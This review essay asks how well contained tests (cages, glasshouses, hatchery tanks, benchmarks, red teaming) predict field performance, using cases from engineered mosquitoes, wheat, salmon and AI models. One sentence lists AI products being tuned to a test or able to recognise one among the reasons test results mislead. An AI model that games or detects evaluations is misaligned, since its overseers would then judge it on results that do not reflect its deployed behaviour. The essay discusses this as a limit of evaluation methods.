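# How well pre-release and contained testing predicts the real-world performance of engineered systems

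## What a contained test is and how its predictions are scored

Engineers, plant breeders and software developers usually try a new product under controlled conditions before they release it. A contained test keeps the product being tested from affecting the outside world. Examples include testing mosquitoes in a cage, maize in a glasshouse, a car on a closed track, or an AI model in a computer environment with no internet connection. The field is the set of conditions in which the released product has to work, which for an AI model means its deployment to real users. Most developers move from contained tests to the field through staged testing, in which they run a sequence of trials, each larger or more realistic than the last, and decide after each one whether to go on.

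One reason to contain a test is that some releases are hard to reverse. Researchers are developing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of the offspring and so spreads through a wild population by itself. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) warns that there are few ways to control or repair the damage if a self-sustaining drive causes harm.

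Researchers also use contained tests because they can control the conditions. In a growth chamber they can change the light while holding temperature and water steady, whereas outdoors all three vary together. This control has a known drawback. *Measuring the dynamic photosynthome*, an article on measuring photosynthesis, cites a meta-analysis of plant studies that found only a moderate correlation between traits in the laboratory and the same traits in the field. Containment also limits what researchers can study. At a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Genetically Engineered Organisms, Wildlife, and Habitat* (2008), ecologists noted that restrictions on field trials may leave them little choice but to study unmodified stand-ins, which may or may not behave like the engineered organism.

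### The usual stages

| Organisms | Machines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Component test | Benchmark |
| Cage or glasshouse | Developmental test | Expert probing |
| Confined field trial | Operational test | Limited release |
| Open release | General service | General release |

The rows correspond only roughly. For example, a confined field trial of a crop keeps the plants from spreading, but a limited release of an AI model gives real users access to it.

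WHO recommends testing genetically modified mosquitoes in four phases. Phase 1 begins with small laboratory studies, followed by tests on larger populations in indoor cages. Phase 2 uses a large outdoor cage that imitates the disease-endemic setting (a semi-field trial), a small release at a site isolated by geography or climate, or both in turn. Phase 3 is a series of open releases of increasing size, duration and complexity. Phase 4 is surveillance after a country has adopted the mosquitoes as a public health tool. A national authority approves each move up to Phase 3 and makes the final decision on deployment, and developers may have to repeat a phase before they meet the requirements for the next. If the mosquitoes carry a gene drive, a few escaped insects could establish the modification in the wild, so WHO advises regulators to treat even an outdoor cage as the first stage of field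 release where the target species lives nearby.

Modified crops are also tested in stages. *Transportability of confined field trial data for environmental risk assessment* (Garcia-Alonso, Hendley and colleagues, 2014) describes the middle stage, in which the crop grows in open soil under rules that stop it from escaping, crossing with related plants or establishing itself. The plots are small. India capped its first level of trials at 0.4 hectares, and Canada allowed at most one hectare per site. Trial managers grow the modified crop beside a nearly identical unmodified one and control weeds, pests and diseases in both, which makes any difference between the two easier to see. However, a farmer who sprays less will grow the crop under harsher conditions than those in the trial.

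For machines, a component test checks a single part on a bench. A developmental test checks the assembled machine against its specification, usually with the maker's engineers operating it. In an operational test, the kind of people who will use the machine operate it in conditions close to real service.

AI developers start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Specialists then try to provoke bad behaviour, which the industry calls red teaming. After that, a small group of customers may get access before everyone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run several kinds of test side by side. In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), "model testing" uses fixed prompts to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming applies stress, and "field testing" shows how people engage with the application in regular use. *Assessing Risks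 and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST's field testing was still a contained test by the definition above, because the people in it were testers with set tasks, such as planning a meal.

The choice of test made a large difference to the example scores that NIST (2025) published, where 10 is the worst possible. A meal-planning application did worse on fixed prompts than in field testing, scoring 6.30 on eight prompts and 2.80 in the field. A travel planner did better on fixed prompts, scoring 0.72 on five prompts and 2.36 in the field. Two applications are too few to show which pattern is more common.

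### Direction, ranking and size

Predictive validity is how closely a test's results agree with results in the field. A test can correctly predict the direction of a change (whether failures will rise or fall), the ranking of candidates (which design is best), or the size of an outcome (how many failures there will be). Much confusion about whether a test "worked" comes from mixing these up.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A firm wants to replace a pump that fails 10 times per 1,000 hours in service. It runs three new designs on a test bench and later installs all of them.

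| Design | Failures per 1,000 hours, bench | Failures per 1,000 hours, service | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| C | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |

The ratio error is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. Here every prediction is wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more, but the ranking is perfect. A buyer who wants the best of the three designs correctly chooses A, but a maintenance manager who stocks spare parts for A according to the bench figure runs out after about 400 hours. Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the test correctly predicts a rise or fall. It is one in three here, because the bench tests predicted that all three designs would improve on the old pump's 10 failures and only A did.

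The firm got the direction wrong because it compared a bench figure for the new pumps with a service figure for the old one. If it had tested the old pump on the same bench and counted, say, 3.5 failures, it would have correctly concluded that A was better and that B and C were worse. A good comparison within the test can get the direction right even when every absolute number is wrong, which is why crop trials include the unmodified plant.

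A test can also predict failure counts closely and still rank two designs in the wrong order. Suppose pump A fails 11 times on the bench and 10 times in service, while pump B fails 10 times on the bench and 11 times in service. Each prediction is off by a factor of only 1.1, but a firm relying on the test would choose pump B, which is slightly worse in service.

Researchers who validate driving simulators have long distinguished between absolute and relative validity. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, call a simulator's validity "absolute" when it yields the same numerical values as the road, and "relative" when the values differ but the effects of some change agree in direction and magnitude. They cite a 2011 review of 33 validation studies, in which only six showed absolute validity on any measure and most reported some form of relative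 validity. In their own experiment, thirty drivers used two simulators and also drove a real route with an expert assessor beside them. The simulators largely agreed with each other, but performance in them bore little relation to the errors the assessor recorded on the road. Agreement between two contained tests is therefore weak evidence that either one predicts performance in the field.

Recent work on AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, has concentrated on ranking. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) defines predictive validity as the correlation between a system's rank on the tasks used to score it and its rank on tasks outside that set. Its main evidence comes from a 149-team competition for industrial maintenance agents. The paper uses the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same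 order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On the planning track, the correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the order held up fairly well, but the mean score fell by 11.3 points. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.64 to +0.45, which is too wide to show whether the ranking was worthless or moderately useful.

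The hidden evaluation was also a contained test, so neither figure measures how closely test results match performance in deployment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains why the distinction between testing and deployment matters, using validity theory, which psychologists developed to determine what can be inferred from a test score. Machine learning researchers typically use a benchmark score to infer performance on unseen cases drawn at random from the same source. Real users' tasks are not a random sample from that source, so inferring their experience from the score needs separate justification.

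### What the published record leaves out

Contained tests that failed to predict field results are easy to find, partly because a surprise makes a better article than a confirmation. When field results match the contained test, the match may be reported only in a paragraph of a licence application. Agreement is also harder to prove than disagreement. Groeger and Murphy point out that a study finding no difference between simulator and road may have had too little statistical power to detect one. A list of famous failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often contained tests fail. There is also an opposite bias of unknown size, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about products that disappointed after release.

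For AI models, the larger problem is that researchers rarely check benchmark scores against the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent (*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, 2026). A recent exception is forecasts that a developer makes before releasing a model and checks afterward.

Using contained tests to decide which candidates advance creates a less obvious bias. WHO makes open release contingent on satisfactory results in confinement, and most developers apply a similar rule. Candidates that fail the contained test seldom reach the field, so how they would have performed there is usually unknown. Those that do reach it have good test scores, and scores that vary little can explain little of the variation in outcomes, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

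The size of the effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let r be the correlation between test score and field result across all candidates, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of test scores among the released candidates, divided by the spread among all of them. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among released candidates is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

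Suppose a good test has r = 0.7 and normally distributed scores. If the developer releases only the higher-scoring half of the candidates, u is 0.60 and the correlation among them falls to 0.51. If the developer releases only the top tenth, u is 0.41 and the correlation is 0.37. An analyst who saw only those products would think the test mediocre, although its main contribution was to screen out the bad candidates. Plant breeders constantly face this problem because they discard most of their lines between rounds of yield trials. Bunched scores cause a related problem even when no candidates are screened out. In the competition that Patel and colleagues analysed, the 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores.

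However, the formula does not justify every weak test. It assumes that the same linear relationship holds for rejected candidates, which nobody has observed in the field. A correlation of 0.37 among released products can result from a good test followed by harsh selection or a poor test followed by mild selection. Testers can distinguish these cases only by sending some of the candidates that failed to a more realistic trial.

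### Performance and side effects

Some regulators do this when they test for harm. *Bt* crops make an insecticidal protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Before approval, laboratory workers expose harmless or useful invertebrates to the protein, typically at more than ten times the expected dose. If the animals are unharmed, regulators may judge the risk minimal. Otherwise, semi-field or field studies follow, which reveal false alarms.

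*Extrapolating non-target risk of Bt crops from laboratory to field* (Duan, Lundgren and colleagues, 2009) compared 74 laboratory studies with 52 independent field studies. It included industry reports from the US Environmental Protection Agency's files, which somewhat reduced publication bias. For proteins aimed at caterpillars, the laboratory studies correctly predicted fewer non-target moths and butterflies. Predators survived less well in the laboratory when they ate prey that had fed on the protein, but this was a false alarm, because their numbers did not fall in the field.

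The results for parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside a host such as a caterpillar, are the most instructive. Assays that gave parasitoids the protein directly found no significant harm, but field studies found clear declines. Assays that let them grow inside caterpillars that had eaten the protein correctly predicted a decline but underestimated its size. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the laboratory studies measured survival and the field studies measured abundance. The analysis put both on a common scale by dividing each difference by its standard deviation.

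Duan and colleagues attribute the field decline largely to a shortage of hosts. The crop killed the caterpillars, as intended, and the specialists that depended on them became scarcer. A performance trial, which tests only whether the crop works, could have predicted the pest control perfectly without detecting this harmful side effect. WHO accordingly evaluates the efficacy and safety of modified mosquitoes separately and requires satisfactory results on both before testing moves to the next phase.

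Tests for harm and tests of performance also need different scoring. Duan and colleagues count a laboratory test for harm as successful if it is accurate or errs on the side of caution, and testers who use a tenfold dose are not trying to predict the size of the effect. A forecast of performance can't err safely in either direction, because a developer loses money on an optimistic error and may abandon a good product after a pessimistic one. Another weakness of performance tests is that they often rely on a proxy measure, a quantity that is easier to obtain than the outcome that matters. Phase 2 mosquito trials, for example, can count mosquitoes, but WHO notes that they will only rarely provide information about disease.

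The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same separation for AI models, between what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and describes current methods for testing both as unreliable. It cites a study in a medical setting in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Test results can differ from field performance for several reasons. Genetic effects can change with the environment, and cages simplify the life of a wild insect. A test may not include ordinary operators and users, and winners may be selected on noisy or indirect scores. Some failures are too rare to detect in a trial of practical size. Products may be tuned to a test or able to recognise one, and some changes begin only after release.

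## Genetic effects that change between glasshouse, tank and field

Plant breeders have long known that a gene can raise yield in one place and lower it in another. They call this genotype-by-environment interaction: a genetic difference whose effect changes in size or sign from one environment to another. The usual model treats each measurement as a sum:

outcome = mean + genotype + environment + interaction + error

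The mean is the average over all the varieties and places in a trial. The genotype term is the difference between one variety's average across all places and that mean. The environment term is the difference between one place's average across all varieties and the mean. The interaction is the difference from the mean that remains for a particular variety in a particular place after accounting for both terms, and the error is the variation among plots that had identical treatment.

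### When the interaction reverses a result

Suppose a trial compares a modified line with an unmodified control in a glasshouse and in a field. The genotype term is +g for the modified line and −g for the control. The interaction is +h for the modified line in the glasshouse and −h in the field. The control has the opposite signs, because the interaction terms must sum to zero for each line and each place. Both lines share the environment term of the place where they grow, so it drops out when the analyst subtracts the control from the modified line:

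glasshouse difference = 2g + 2h

field difference = 2g − 2h

The result reverses whenever the interaction, h, is larger in magnitude than the genetic effect, g. With g = 0.2 and h = 0.6 tonnes per hectare, for example, the modified line yields 1.6 tonnes per hectare more than the control in the glasshouse and 0.8 less in the field. Growing a control beside the modified line removes the environment term from the comparison, which may be very large, but does not remove the interaction.

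Some interactions between genotype and environment depend only on the scale of measurement. If a modified line yields 10% more than its control everywhere, its advantage is 0.2 tonnes where the control yields 2 tonnes and 0.6 tonnes where the control yields 6, so there is an interaction in tonnes but not in percentages. An interaction is more serious when the line yields more than its control in one environment and less in another, because that reversal remains on any scale that keeps the yields in the same order.

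### Wheat with a gene against mildew

*Transgene × Environment Interactions in Genetically Modified Wheat* (Zeller, Kalinina and colleagues, 2010) reports a reversal of this kind in spring wheat carrying an inserted wheat gene, *Pm3b*, that protects against the leaf fungus powdery mildew. The study used four modified lines, each with the gene at a different point in the genome. Each line was paired with its own control, a sibling line descended from the same transformed plant that had not inherited the gene.

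In the glasshouse, each plant grew alone in a pot at one of three fertiliser levels, with daily watering. Mildew appeared naturally after a month. In the field, at a research station in Zurich, the researchers sowed 400 seeds in each plot of about one square metre and used two fertiliser levels.

In the glasshouse, the modified lines yielded an average of 3.23 tonnes per hectare (scaled up from pots), against 1.60 for the controls, a gain of 1.63 tonnes. In the field, they yielded significantly less than the controls. The glasshouse gain is the sum of the modification's average effect across the two environments and an interaction, which raises the difference in the glasshouse and lowers it by the same amount in the field. Since the field difference was negative, the interaction must have been larger than the average effect, so it accounted for more than half of the glasshouse gain.

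The lines differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Line 4 had the highest glasshouse yield of the four modified lines, at 4.19 tonnes, but yielded 48% less than its control in the field. Line 2 yielded 56% less. Line 1 was very similar to its control and did best in the field, but a breeder selecting on glasshouse performance would have discarded it.

The intended effect held up much better. The gene increased mildew resistance in both places. In the field, the researchers found no infected plants in lines 2 and 4, and 12.5% infected in lines 1 and 3.

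Differences in mildew probably explain part of the reversal. Infection was heavier in the glasshouse, so the controls there were sicker and resistance gave a larger advantage. Zeller and colleagues suggest that resistance also has a physiological drawback, so it brings a net benefit only when mildew is heavy and other stresses are light. In the field the plants had to compete with neighbours and may have suffered from drought.

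Results from half of the glasshouse plants support this explanation, but the main analysis leaves them out. The researchers had sprayed these plants with fungicide to imitate an environment without mildew. The controls benefited from the spray, while the modified lines yielded less than they did unsprayed, and less than the sprayed controls. The gene's effect on yield had therefore already turned from positive to negative inside the glasshouse once the mildew was gone. Zeller and colleagues excluded the sprayed plants because the high dose had temporarily yellowed some leaves, and they note that the chemical may have interacted with the gene. Their caution is reasonable, but the exclusion means that the doubled yield applies only to plants under heavy mildew attack.

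Unlike yield, ergot infection could be assessed only in the field, where this fungus of cereal seeds occurred naturally. It never appeared in the glasshouse. Two of the modified lines had up to 40 times as much ergot as their controls, with about 1% of seeds infected, which is enough to reduce grain quality. The same two lines also had some misshapen flower spikes, seen only in the field, which may have let the spores in.

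Vandals damaged 53 of the 64 field plots early in flowering. The researchers adjusted the yields for this and mention similar results from a second season, then unpublished. Their combined analysis found a highly significant interaction, but comparing one glasshouse with one field can't show how glasshouses and fields differ in general. The yield losses were also unusually large. Zeller and colleagues cite a 5% loss in commercial herbicide-resistant soybeans and a 12% loss from a rust-resistance gene in wheat, which other researchers had considered very large. Commercial developers discard most lines that behave oddly before anyone publishes on them, so the experiment doesn't indicate how common such reversals are.

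### Salmon in hatchery tanks and artificial streams

Researchers at Fisheries and Oceans Canada, a government department, study coho salmon with an added growth-hormone gene that is not subject to the body's normal controls, so the fish eat more and grow faster. If such fish escaped from a farm, they might eat wild fish or outcompete them. The researchers cannot test this by releasing some, because eradicating them afterwards would be essentially impossible in many waters (Devlin, Sundström and Leggatt, 2015, *Assessing Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Growth-Accelerated Genetically Engineered Fishes*). They have instead built "naturalised" streams inside a secure facility, with gravel, logs, creek water and live prey. Tests in these streams are still contained, but the conditions are closer to the field than those in a bare tank.

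Sundström, Lõhmus and colleagues (2007), in *Gene–environment interactions influence ecological consequences of transgenic animals*, raised modified and ordinary coho in both settings and measured how much live prey the fish ate under stream conditions. The Nature Institute, a non-profit research group, summarises the results for one-year-old fish as follows:

| Where the fish grew up | Weight of modified fish relative to ordinary fish | Live prey eaten by modified fish | Live prey eaten by ordinary fish |
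|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchery tank | 23 times | 78% | 58% |
| Naturalised stream | 2 times | 74% | 62% |

Devlin and colleagues give slightly different weight ratios for the experiment, more than 25 in tanks and less than two in streams. The French publication Inf'OGM reports that the stream-reared modified fish were only 20% longer than ordinary ones, which would make a fish of the same shape about 1.7 times as heavy.

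Modified fish were heavier and ate more prey wherever they had grown up, but in the stream the growth advantage almost disappeared and the gap in prey eaten shrank from 20 percentage points to 12. In the hatchery the fish had unlimited commercial feed and no predators, so a large appetite had no drawback and led directly to growth. A stream has less food, and fish that take risks to get it are more likely to be eaten.

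Devlin and colleagues add that ordinary salmon grow similarly in tanks, in naturalised streams and in the wild. A researcher who compared growth in the hatchery tank and the wild using only ordinary fish would have found good agreement, and would not have discovered that the tank was misleading for modified fish.

Hatchery tests overstated the hazard from modified fish that hatch in a stream, but escaped farm fish have grown up in tanks. Sundström, Tymchuk and colleagues (2009), in *Sustained predation effects of hatchery-reared transgenic coho salmon Oncorhynchus kisutch*, tested whether tank-reared fish become less predatory after release into a naturalised stream. They compared modified and ordinary hatchery-reared fish of similar size. Modified fish that had been on restricted rations ate 2.7 times as much prey as ordinary fish in the first month and 3.8 times as much in the second. Modified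 fish that had eaten their fill beforehand did not differ significantly from ordinary fish. The surviving prey grew faster in the second month, so their total weight was about the same in all groups.

*Growth-enhanced coho salmon invading other salmon species populations* describes a related experiment in which the resident fish were three kinds of young salmon and trout. Stream-reared modified coho affected the residents about as much as ordinary coho did, but modified coho that had first grown large in a hatchery significantly reduced the residents' survival and growth. The hatchery is therefore a fairly good test environment for first-generation escapees but a poor one for their descendants, which would grow up in streams.

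Later experiments at the same laboratory varied the conditions separately to see which mattered. On commercial feed, the modified fish had a large size advantage in both bare and landscaped tanks. On natural food, the advantage mostly vanished, except when the fish could eat as much as they wanted in a landscaped tank. Crowding also suppressed the advantage. Modified fry survived better than ordinary fry, worse, or equally well, depending on food, shelter and predators.

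Leggatt, Sundström and colleagues (2016), in *Alternate Directed Anthropogenic Shifts in Genotype Result in Different Ecological Outcomes*, added domesticated coho, bred over generations for fast growth, to the comparison. The modified fish grew most in simple tanks with unlimited food, while the domesticated fish grew and survived best in naturalised streams, so the ranking depended on where the fish were tested. *Growth-Enhanced Transgenic Coho Salmon (Oncorhynchus kisutch) Strains Have Varied Success* reports that strains with different growth-hormone constructs also responded differently to the same changes in environment, and concludes that a risk estimate for one strain can't be extrapolated with certainty to another.

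Devlin and colleagues expect laboratory data to apply to nature more safely when an effect is extremely large and insensitive to conditions, as severely impaired swimming might be. They also think poor fitness in nature is more likely if every effect of a modification proves harmful across a range of laboratory and naturalised conditions. In the model, g is large compared with h in these cases. Establishing that requires tests in several environments, because results from a single one can't separate g from h.

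### A survival cost that the hatchery missed

Hatchery tests do not always overstate genetic effects. Crossin, Sundström and colleagues (2015), in *Early Life-History Consequences of Growth-Hormone Transgenesis in Rainbow Trout*, put newly feeding trout fry into stream mesocosms, tanks landscaped to imitate part of an ecosystem. Each of four sections held about 100 modified and 100 ordinary fry. After two weeks the researchers added a predatory trout to two of the sections, and on day 24 they counted the survivors.

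| Setting | Modified fry surviving | Ordinary fry surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchery tank | 74% | 75% |
| Stream without predators | about 30% | 81% |
| Stream with predators | 8% | 31% |

Researchers who tested the fish only in a hatchery, or only briefly in a stream, would have concluded that the gene had no effect on early survival, since survival in the streams did not differ between the two types during the first two weeks. Crossin and colleagues attribute the later deaths partly to a metabolism that needs more food than a poor stream supplies. They analysed the hatchery fish separately, as a reference group, so the comparison between tank and stream is less rigorous than the comparison within each stream.

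In a second experiment, the researchers kept fry in the hatchery for 60 days after first feeding, then moved them to streams for 132 days over the winter. This time, modified and ordinary fish survived equally well, with or without predators, and the modified fish grew faster. The fish's age alone may not explain the different result, because the season had also changed, the fish had more food, and the modified fish were about twice as heavy as the ordinary ones at the start. The study also used only one modified family of trout.

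Results for coho are similarly inconsistent. In 2004, Sundström, Lõhmus and colleagues found that predators killed a much higher share of modified fry than of ordinary fry. According to the Nature Institute, 45% of modified fry and 15% of ordinary fry died when food was plentiful, compared with 67% and 12% when food was scarce. Devlin and colleagues report that later experiments with other predators, older fry or slightly different conditions found no difference. They warn that forecasts for the same animal could differ depending on which of these data sets was used.

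### A lethality gene that depends on diet

Some pest-control programmes release modified male insects that pass a lethal gene to their offspring. These programmes depend on the gene killing reliably. Pérez Gálvez, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Abiotic conditions can modify the penetrance of transgene-based lethality systems*, measured how reliably it kills in laboratory tests on *Drosophila*, the vinegar fly. The antibiotic tetracycline keeps the gene switched off during rearing. Without the antibiotic, the gene should kill every embryo, so the researchers counted any egg that hatched as a failure.

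Under standard conditions, 1.76% of the eggs hatched on average. Failures rose modestly when the embryos' temperature changed, from 0.64% at 25°C to 2.78% at 19°C and 3.00% at 31°C. Food had a larger effect. When the parents spent their first five days as adults on a quarter-strength diet, failures rose from 2.31% to 16.43%. A low-protein diet at the same stage raised them to 11.16%, but when the mothers ate that diet only as larvae, failures fell from 2.88% to 0.70%. Of the 19 conditions that involved longer exposure to altered temperature or food, 8 made the gene significantly less reliable.

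On the quarter-strength diet, the size of the error depends heavily on the score used. The failure rate rose from 2.31% to 16.43%, a ratio error of about 7, but the share of embryos killed fell only from 97.7% to 83.6%, a ratio of less than 1.2. A programme manager trying to suppress pests might accept that drop, whereas a regulator estimating how many modified insects will survive would have to raise the estimate sevenfold. Hatching is also a strict measure of failure, since a larva that hatches may still die before adulthood.

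The amount of RNA that the embryos made from the inserted genes explained little of the variation in failures, although Pérez Gálvez and colleagues had expected failures to follow the genes' activity. An earlier study of a similar construct counted moving larvae instead of hatched eggs and found that failures disappeared at high temperatures. The 2025 experiments did not include a field release, and they used a different construct from the one in the best-known modified mosquitoes. They do show that a failure rate measured on one standard diet and at one temperature does not fully describe the gene.

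### Moving field data between countries

If environments always altered genetic effects as much as in Zeller's wheat, every country would need its own trials of every crop. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues argue that this is often wasteful, because confined field trials in one country could serve regulators in another with similar growing conditions. They set four conditions for accepting foreign data:

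1. The trial must meet the receiving country's minimum requirements for conduct and reporting.
2. The climate, environment and farming practices at the trial sites must be relevant to the places where farmers will grow the crop.
3. The regulator must have an evidence-based justification for accepting the data.
4. The regulator must have a scientific way to decide whether the foreign data are sufficient or more trials are necessary.

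The authors have an evident interest in the question. One worked for Monsanto in Argentina, and two others belonged to branches of the International Life Sciences Institute, which receives substantial industry funding. The group also included scientists from the US Environmental Protection Agency, a Swiss government research institute, the University of Buenos Aires and Paraguay's agriculture ministry. Companies would save money if regulators accepted the proposal, but the paper argues that public laboratories and small firms would benefit most because they can least afford to repeat trials.

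Its main scientific argument is that location, season, variety and farming practice affect crop measurements more than genetic modification does. The control removes differences between locations, so they are a problem only if the difference between the modified crop and its control also changes. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues state that studies often find differences between varieties grown under very different conditions, but not between a modified crop and its counterpart grown side by side. If the modified crop and its counterpart barely differ at any site, the interaction must be small too. This is compatible with the wheat results, because crops that reach the approval stage have usually survived years of selection in the field, whereas Zeller's lines had never grown outdoors.

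Regulators already accept foreign data on the composition of imported food, and Canada has sometimes approved cultivation on foreign data alone. Pesticide regulators use field studies from other regions when the soils are comparable. These decisions show that officials found the data adequate, which is weaker evidence than a check of the predictions against local results. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues say a workable framework should include validation against historical data, but their proposal is conceptual. A direct test would take crops with trials in both countries, predict the local differences from the foreign ones, and report the errors.

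The interaction model also explains why regulators ask for several sites. Let s be the standard deviation, from site to site, of the true difference between the modified crop and its control. Let e be the standard deviation of the measured difference between pairs of plots within a site. With n sites and r pairs of plots at each, the standard error of the average difference is

√(s²/n + e²/(n·r)).

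Suppose s and e are both 0.5 tonnes per hectare. Forty pairs of plots at one site give a standard error of 0.51, while spreading them over eight sites reduces it to 0.19. Adding more plots at a single site reduces only the second term, so a precise estimate from one place can still be far from the average elsewhere. European guidance asks for agronomic comparisons at eight locations. The formula assumes that these are a fair sample of the places where the crop will grow, which is also the purpose of the second condition for foreign data. Even then, the formula describes only the average, and an individual farmer still faces the full variation between sites.

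### The same AI model in different software

AI models have a loosely similar problem. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. But its behaviour also depends on the developer's standing instructions, the tools it can use, and the software that passes information to it and carries out its actions, so two companies can run identical weights and get different behaviour. In terms of the genetic model above, the weights correspond to the genotype and everything around them to the environment.

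In NIST's pilot, for example, the meal planner did worse than the travel planner in both kinds of test, but the gap shrank from 5.58 points on fixed prompts to 0.44 with human testers. Each application has only one published score per test, so we can't separate the interaction from error.

By analogy, a developer who compares a new model with the current one in the same software shouldn't assume that the better performer will also do better in a customer's different set-up. Checking a test environment against an older model's record in deployment is useful but insufficient, because the environment may affect the new model differently, just as tests on ordinary salmon could not show how the hatchery tank affected modified ones. Adding a thousand questions in one configuration also doesn't replace testing in several.

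The wheat and salmon figures can't be used to estimate how often or how badly AI tests fail, because they come from biological mechanisms that software doesn't share. Developers can also copy the weights exactly and run them in the customer's actual software before release, whereas fish biologists can't reproduce an ocean in a laboratory. If the copy of that software is imperfect, developers can measure how much error this adds, as recent work on forecasting misbehaviour has done. Hatchery salmon carried their feeding habits into the stream, but a model with fixed weights and no stored memory starts each conversation in the same state, so it carries no habits over from testing.

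## Engineered mosquitoes in laboratory cages, outdoor cages and the open

A lethal gene like the one Pérez Gálvez and colleagues tested in vinegar flies can shrink a pest population only if the males that carry it find mates. Developers have used this approach in *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that spreads dengue. They release only males, which do not bite. Females of this species usually mate just once, so a female that mates with an engineered male leaves few or no daughters that can breed.

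The British company Oxitec and its partners developed two strains, OX513A and OX3604C. In OX513A, more than 95% of the offspring die before adulthood. In OX3604C, the daughters cannot fly and so cannot mate, while the sons survive and can pass the gene on. As in the vinegar flies, tetracycline keeps the gene switched off during rearing.

### Mating competitiveness

Suppose each female in a wild population leaves an average of R daughters that survive to breed. If a share P of the females mate with engineered males and leave no such daughters, the average falls to R(1 − P), and the population shrinks once P exceeds 1 − 1/R. With R = 2, engineered males need more than half of the matings. In real populations, larvae that die early leave more food for the others, which complicates the calculation. *Suppression of a Field Population of Aedes aegypti in Brazil* (Carvalho, McKemey and colleagues,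 2015) cites models that put the threshold between 13% and 57% of matings.

The share P depends on how many males a programme releases and on how good they are at winning mates. Mating competitiveness, C, separates the two:

C = P·W / (O·(1 − P))

Here O is the number of engineered males in the area and W is the number of wild males. C is the number of matings per engineered male divided by the number per wild male, so a value of 1 means engineered and wild males are equally successful. For example, if 300 engineered males share an area with 100 wild males and get 60% of the matings, then C = 0.6 × 100 / (300 × 0.4) = 0.5.

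By the same formula, a programme must maintain 1/C engineered males for every wild one to obtain half of the matings, which is 2 if C is 0.5 and 33 if C is 0.03. Poor competitors can still suppress a population if the programme can release enough of them. A developer quoted by the University of Oxford said that released males would never be as competitive as wild ones and "just have to be reasonably good".

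Researchers can't watch matings in a town, so they estimate P from eggs. Both engineered strains carry a fluorescent marker, so larvae that glow under the microscope had an engineered father. Researchers estimate the ratio of engineered to wild males from trapped adults.

### OX3604C fails in outdoor cages

OX3604C worked in the laboratory as its developers intended. In *Genetic elimination of dengue vector mosquitoes*, de Valdez, Nimmo and colleagues (2011) added 8.5 to 10 engineered males for each target male every week to large indoor cages that held stable populations. All three target populations died out within 10 to 20 weeks.

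Facchinelli, Valerio and colleagues (2013), in *Field Cage Studies and Progressive Evaluation of Genetically-Engineered Mosquitoes*, then ran a similar experiment outdoors in southern Mexico, where dengue is endemic. They put up ten mesh cages, each 6 by 3 by 2 metres, under a roof that kept off direct sun. Temperatures ranged from about 15°C to 42°C over the trial. A local strain bred in the cages for 16 weeks. The researchers then released about 1,000 engineered males a week into five cages, roughly ten for each local male, and kept the other five as controls.

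After 17 weeks, egg production had fallen significantly in four of the five treated cages, but none of the populations had died out. As local mosquitoes became scarcer, the ratio of engineered to local males rose, and in one cage it reached 1,000 to 1 without eliminating the population.

Facchinelli and colleagues fitted a simulation model to the data from each cage to find out how large a reproductive disadvantage in engineered males would explain this. The males' reproductive success had to be an average of 97% lower than that of local males. With that disadvantage, the model predicted that extinction would take 37 weeks on average.

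The researchers also measured mating directly. With equal numbers of engineered and local males, the engineered males had an average mating disadvantage of 10.8%. In the large outdoor cages, at a ratio of ten to one, the disadvantage was 59.1%. The study calculated the disadvantage as 1 − C, so these results correspond to a competitiveness (C) of about 0.9 and 0.4. Even the larger disadvantage is too small to explain the outcome, because the model would have produced some extinctions with a disadvantage of 59%. A one-day mating test measures only one component of fitness, and the study did not identify the others.

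The equal-numbers tests were also very noisy. In one insectary test, 23 females laid eggs fathered only by engineered males and 6 laid eggs fathered only by local males. In a repeat of the test, the counts were 6 and 19, so a test with about 30 females can evidently favor either group of males.

Staged testing caught this failure before any open release. A programme that went straight from the laboratory to a town would have expected elimination within months and probably not achieved it. However, Facchinelli and colleagues point out that nobody had released OX3604C in the open, so it was unknown whether laboratory or outdoor cages better predicted its field performance. The strain might still have been useful with much larger releases. The model applies the fitness cost at mating, so a cost of 97% roughly equals a competitiveness of 0.03, and OX513A has suppressed wild populations with competitiveness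 that low.

### OX513A does worse in the open but still works

Before the first release of OX513A, on Grand Cayman in the Caribbean, researchers put ten engineered males, ten males of the local strain and ten local females in a laboratory cage, and repeated the test five times. Of the 31 females that gave usable results, 17 had mated with an engineered male. C was therefore 17/14, or 1.2, although a sample this small is compatible with values from about 0.6 to 2.7.

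The first open trial seemed to confirm that the males could compete, but its estimate of their competitiveness was imprecise. According to *Engineering the control of mosquito-borne infectious diseases*, a review of the field, the programme released an average of 465 males per hectare per week for four weeks. They made up about 16% of the males in the area and fathered 9.6% of the larvae, which gives a competitiveness of 0.56. The glowing larvae came from only five egg traps, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to almost 2.

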